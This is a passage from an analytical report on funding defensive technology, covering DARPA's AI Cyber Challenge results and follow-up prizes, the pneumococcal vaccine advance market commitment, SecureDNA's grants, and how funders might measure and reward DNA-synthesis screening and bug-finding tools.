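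The scoring rules affected how much teams won. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before the penalty for wrong answers, but finished 8.7 points behind and won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Zhang and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, conclude that reliability explains most of the gap in scores. They estimate that a system that applied standard techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three. One project, for example, needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed some of the systems. The contest was right to reward reliability because it matters to real users too.

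Even when the flaws were planted, experts had to spend time judging the fixes. Zhang and colleagues had two simpler AI agents try to fix the same flaws. Experts read the 110 fixes that passed every automated check and found 46 of them wrong. One stopped an image library from crashing but gave pictures the wrong colours at the edges. The AI models cost about $340 to run, while the expert review took two person-weeks. The contest's top two teams did better, but 16% and 21% of their fixes were still wrong. A funder who pays for every fix that passes an automated test will therefore pay for many bad ones.

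Flaws that nobody planted are even harder to count. DARPA first announced 18, with fixes for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with fixes for 12. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that engineers reproduced 27 possible issues, some of which posed no security concern. For example, the developers of Apache POI, a library for reading office documents, don't treat an ordinary error as a security flaw because they warn users to expect errors of any type.

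### What happened after the prizes

To accept their prizes, teams had to agree to release their systems as open-source software, and all seven did. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than six months later. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines in a cloud environment that the organisers had shut down. The rules gave no points for running on an ordinary computer, so teams had little reason to spend time on it. DARPA could have withheld part of each prize until an outsider had installed the system and run it on a new project.

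Chin and colleagues, from the winning team's university group and Microsoft, built a common framework to solve this problem. They moved Team Atlanta's system onto it and found ten unknown flaws in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation became the framework's permanent host in April 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026). By then the team had found 25 flaws in 16 projects.

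DARPA offered another $1.4 million for using the systems on important real software. A team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. That is $10,000 per flaw, more than the final's running costs per planted flaw, but this work protected people who used the software. The follow-up prizes probably bought more direct protection per dollar than the final did, though they depended on systems that the earlier money had paid for.

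Companies that run critical infrastructure have been slow to adopt these tools. Theori sells its system and has signed fewer than five such organisations. Some companies don't understand how it would work with their equipment, and others can't get permission to use it. Trail of Bits chose not to sell its system, but works with the US health department to find flaws in medical devices.

General-purpose AI models are also getting much better at finding flaws. The finalists say their tools are far cheaper to run, although they have an interest in saying so. A funder paying for upkeep should check each year whether a specialised tool still offers better value than a general model.

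### The vaccine commitment

DARPA paid mainly for test results, whereas the $1.5 billion advance market commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, described earlier, paid for use. People still disagree about how much the commitment achieved.

Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, argues in its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) that the donors chose the wrong disease for encouraging research. A vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries went without it mainly because of its price. Pfizer and GSK, the only suppliers until the end of 2019, received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the money. Their deliveries still fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries.

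Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the programme, accepts part of this criticism. Its final evaluation found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on vaccines already in development. It found that the commitment increased supply and probably coverage, although demand might have been high without it. Kremer and colleagues estimate that 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised if coverage had caught up as slowly as it did for the rotavirus vaccine, though they note that shortages of the rotavirus vaccine were worse.

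The companies received a $3.50 subsidy on about a fifth of their doses, on top of the $3.50 price. MSF considers this too generous. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, because both kept selling when the price fell to $2.90. But they calculate that cutting the price to $2 would have been a mistake if it carried even a 4% risk of the companies refusing to take part. This argument is good for a vaccine known to save many lives cheaply, but weaker for a tool whose benefit is uncertain, because the donor loses less if the supplier refuses.

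Software doesn't need the factories that this commitment encouraged, because another copy of Commec costs almost nothing. A similar commitment might suit physical defences such as protective masks or air filters. The donor should pay for promised capacity, as Gavi did, and not just for each item sold. Otherwise a lone supplier could build a small factory and slowly collect the whole fund.

### SecureDNA, funded on judgement

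SecureDNA is another free program for screening DNA orders, and looks for dangerous sequences as short as 30 base pairs. Unlike the AI Cyber Challenge's finalists, it got its money from people who judged its prospects. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $803,000 for it, and the separate Lightspeed Grants programme added $32,930. In 2025 the Fund recommended another $1.5 million, its fourth-largest grant of the round. Main Track recommenders directed $1,423,000 of this and the Freedom Track the rest.

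This money didn't depend on a test score or a number of users, so SecureDNA could use it for whatever it needed, including salaries. The second grant may have been partly a reward. By 2025 the recommenders could see what SecureDNA had done since 2023, and a team that had wasted the first grant would presumably have struggled to get one nearly twice as large. Repeated grants can give a team a reason to perform well even if it has no investor. But the published amounts don't show how much the recommenders relied on evidence of performance.

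Few people are qualified to judge such work. Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis. A program officer could talk to most of them, but many probably know each other, so an independent test would help the officer avoid relying on their opinions of friends and rivals.

### Measuring an attack that didn't happen

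A funder who wanted to reward screening for the harm it prevents would have to estimate something like

B = A × c × d × H,

where A is the number of attempted attacks each year, c is the chance that an attempt goes through a supplier using the tool, d is the chance that the tool then stops it, and H is the harm that each attack would otherwise do.

Of these, d is the easiest to measure, because a funder can send test orders, much as DARPA planted flaws. If suppliers stop all 300 randomly chosen test orders, the funder can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar orders would get through. Manifund's *Defining Dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* describes a project to write test sets that regulators and developers could use for this. The funder should keep some tests secret, or developers may build tools that recognise the test sequences and little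 else. Even then, a real attacker may try something the testers haven't thought of.

The share of suppliers that screen is also measurable, but can be misleading. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* cites data showing that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. Suppose 90 out of 100 suppliers screened their orders. An attacker who picked a supplier at random would have a 90% chance of being screened, but one who looked for a gap would choose one of the other ten. Paying developers a fixed amount for each new supplier would therefore encourage them to sign up the most willing ones, even though the last few may matter most.

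The funder also needs to know what suppliers would have done otherwise. SecureDNA and Commec are both free. If a supplier switches from one to the other, the new tool gains a user but the world may be no safer.

Nobody can observe A or H directly. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK-focused estimate that screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such estimate has to assume how often people would attempt attacks and how bad the attacks would be. Someone who thinks attacks are a tenth as likely would put the benefit at about 35 pence and conclude that screening costs more than it is worth.

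This uncertainty matters less when a funder compares two screening tools, because A and H are roughly the same for both. The funder only has to compare how well each tool works and where suppliers use it, so a prize for the best screening tool could work well. But a retroactive fund that also covered cyber defence or early warning of epidemics would need to compare the dangers, and its judges would be forecasting again.

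An early-warning system has a similar problem in years without an outbreak. The funder can run drills, for example by adding a harmless marker to a sewage sample and timing how long the system takes to report it. The reporting time would be a much better basis for a reward than the number of alarms, since rewarding alarms could encourage false ones.

### Letting users judge

Software developers can judge some defensive tools well because the results affect their own projects. Fuzzing Brain, the team that had AI write most of its code, has since reported 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects. Woeste says the projects' developers confirmed 43 of them and had already fixed 36. The confirmations and fixes are better evidence of useful work than the 62 reports alone, since developers know which flaws matter in their software.

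Developers can also say which libraries they use directly, but their donations may miss important libraries that those depend on, as Gitcoin found. A funder could combine developers' opinions with dependency records like those Optimism used.

DNA companies are less reliable judges of screening. They notice if a tool is slow, is hard to install or delays harmless orders, and their complaints would help its developers. But they rarely learn about a dangerous order that the tool missed, and a company that wants fewer delays might even prefer a tool that misses more. The people whom screening protects want it to catch dangerous orders, but they have almost no information about whether it does, because they never find out that they were at risk. Users should therefore judge how convenient a tool is, and independent testers should judge how many dangerous orders it catches.

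Counting use instead of asking users creates a different problem, because use can be faked. Commec can check a short sequence in under a second, so if a funder paid a tenth of a cent per check, someone could earn at least $86 a day by having one computer recheck the same harmless sequence. Developers could inflate download counts with a similar script, much as apps could send tokens back and forth to earn Optimism's rewards. A better measure would be the number of suppliers that screen all their orders, confirmed by surprise tests. The tests would cost more, but a supplier that had installed the tool and ignored it would fail them.

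Paying by the number of flaws found can also reward useless work. During the AI Cyber Challenge, a malfunction left one team's system with nothing but more than 1,200 proofs of the same planted flaw. Bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, are a much older form of retroactive reward and have a similar problem. Chin and colleagues report that the open-source project curl closed its bounty programme after AI-written reports overwhelmed the people checking them. The developers of the video software FFmpeg complained that even Google's valid reports came without fixes. Funders can reduce these problems by paying only for fixes that a project's developers accept, and by paying the developers for the time they spend checking.

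### How d/acc donors have given

Vitalik Buterin helped invent quadratic and retroactive funding, but his best-known gifts to defensive causes used neither method. In 2021 he gave large amounts of cryptocurrency directly to Covid relief in India and to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI and biotechnology. He later backed Balvi, a fund that gives directly to research on Covid and other pandemics. The 2021 gifts came before he proposed d/acc, but they fit its aims.

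The Future of Life Institute has also tried the S-process. It joined Jaan Tallinn as a funder in SFF's second round of 2023 and put about $1.5 million into four research and policy groups. Tallinn provided all of SecureDNA's SFF money that year, as well as $548,000 for SecureBio.

Crypto funding methods have directed much less money to defensive technology than ordinary grants and prizes have. Gitcoin's privacy round had a budget of $150,000, and Gitcoin's planned d/acc campaigns never ran. The Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in ordinary grants for open-source security, with support from Google and others. DARPA's prizes were larger still, but DARPA, a government agency, set the rules and chose the judges.

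Donors may give directly out of habit, or because an emergency leaves no time to organise a funding round, so their choices are weak evidence about which method works best. Still, someone who wants to put $10 million into defensive tools can draw on plenty of experience with direct grants and government prizes, but very little with quadratic funding on that scale.

### Customers and purchasing rules

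Grants and rewards can't replace a paying customer or a rule that makes people buy the safer product. Even a free screening tool takes up a DNA company's staff time and may delay its orders, so a company that screens can lose business to one that doesn't. In 2024 the US government published a framework under which federal agencies would require researchers spending federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen, as the Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Such a rule gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, including those that no donor could persuade. In *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) date the first screening software for voluntary use to the mid-2000s, but still discuss "potential funding or regulatory requirements". Donors can pay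 for the tools and tests that would make such a rule practical, but a government has to adopt and enforce it.
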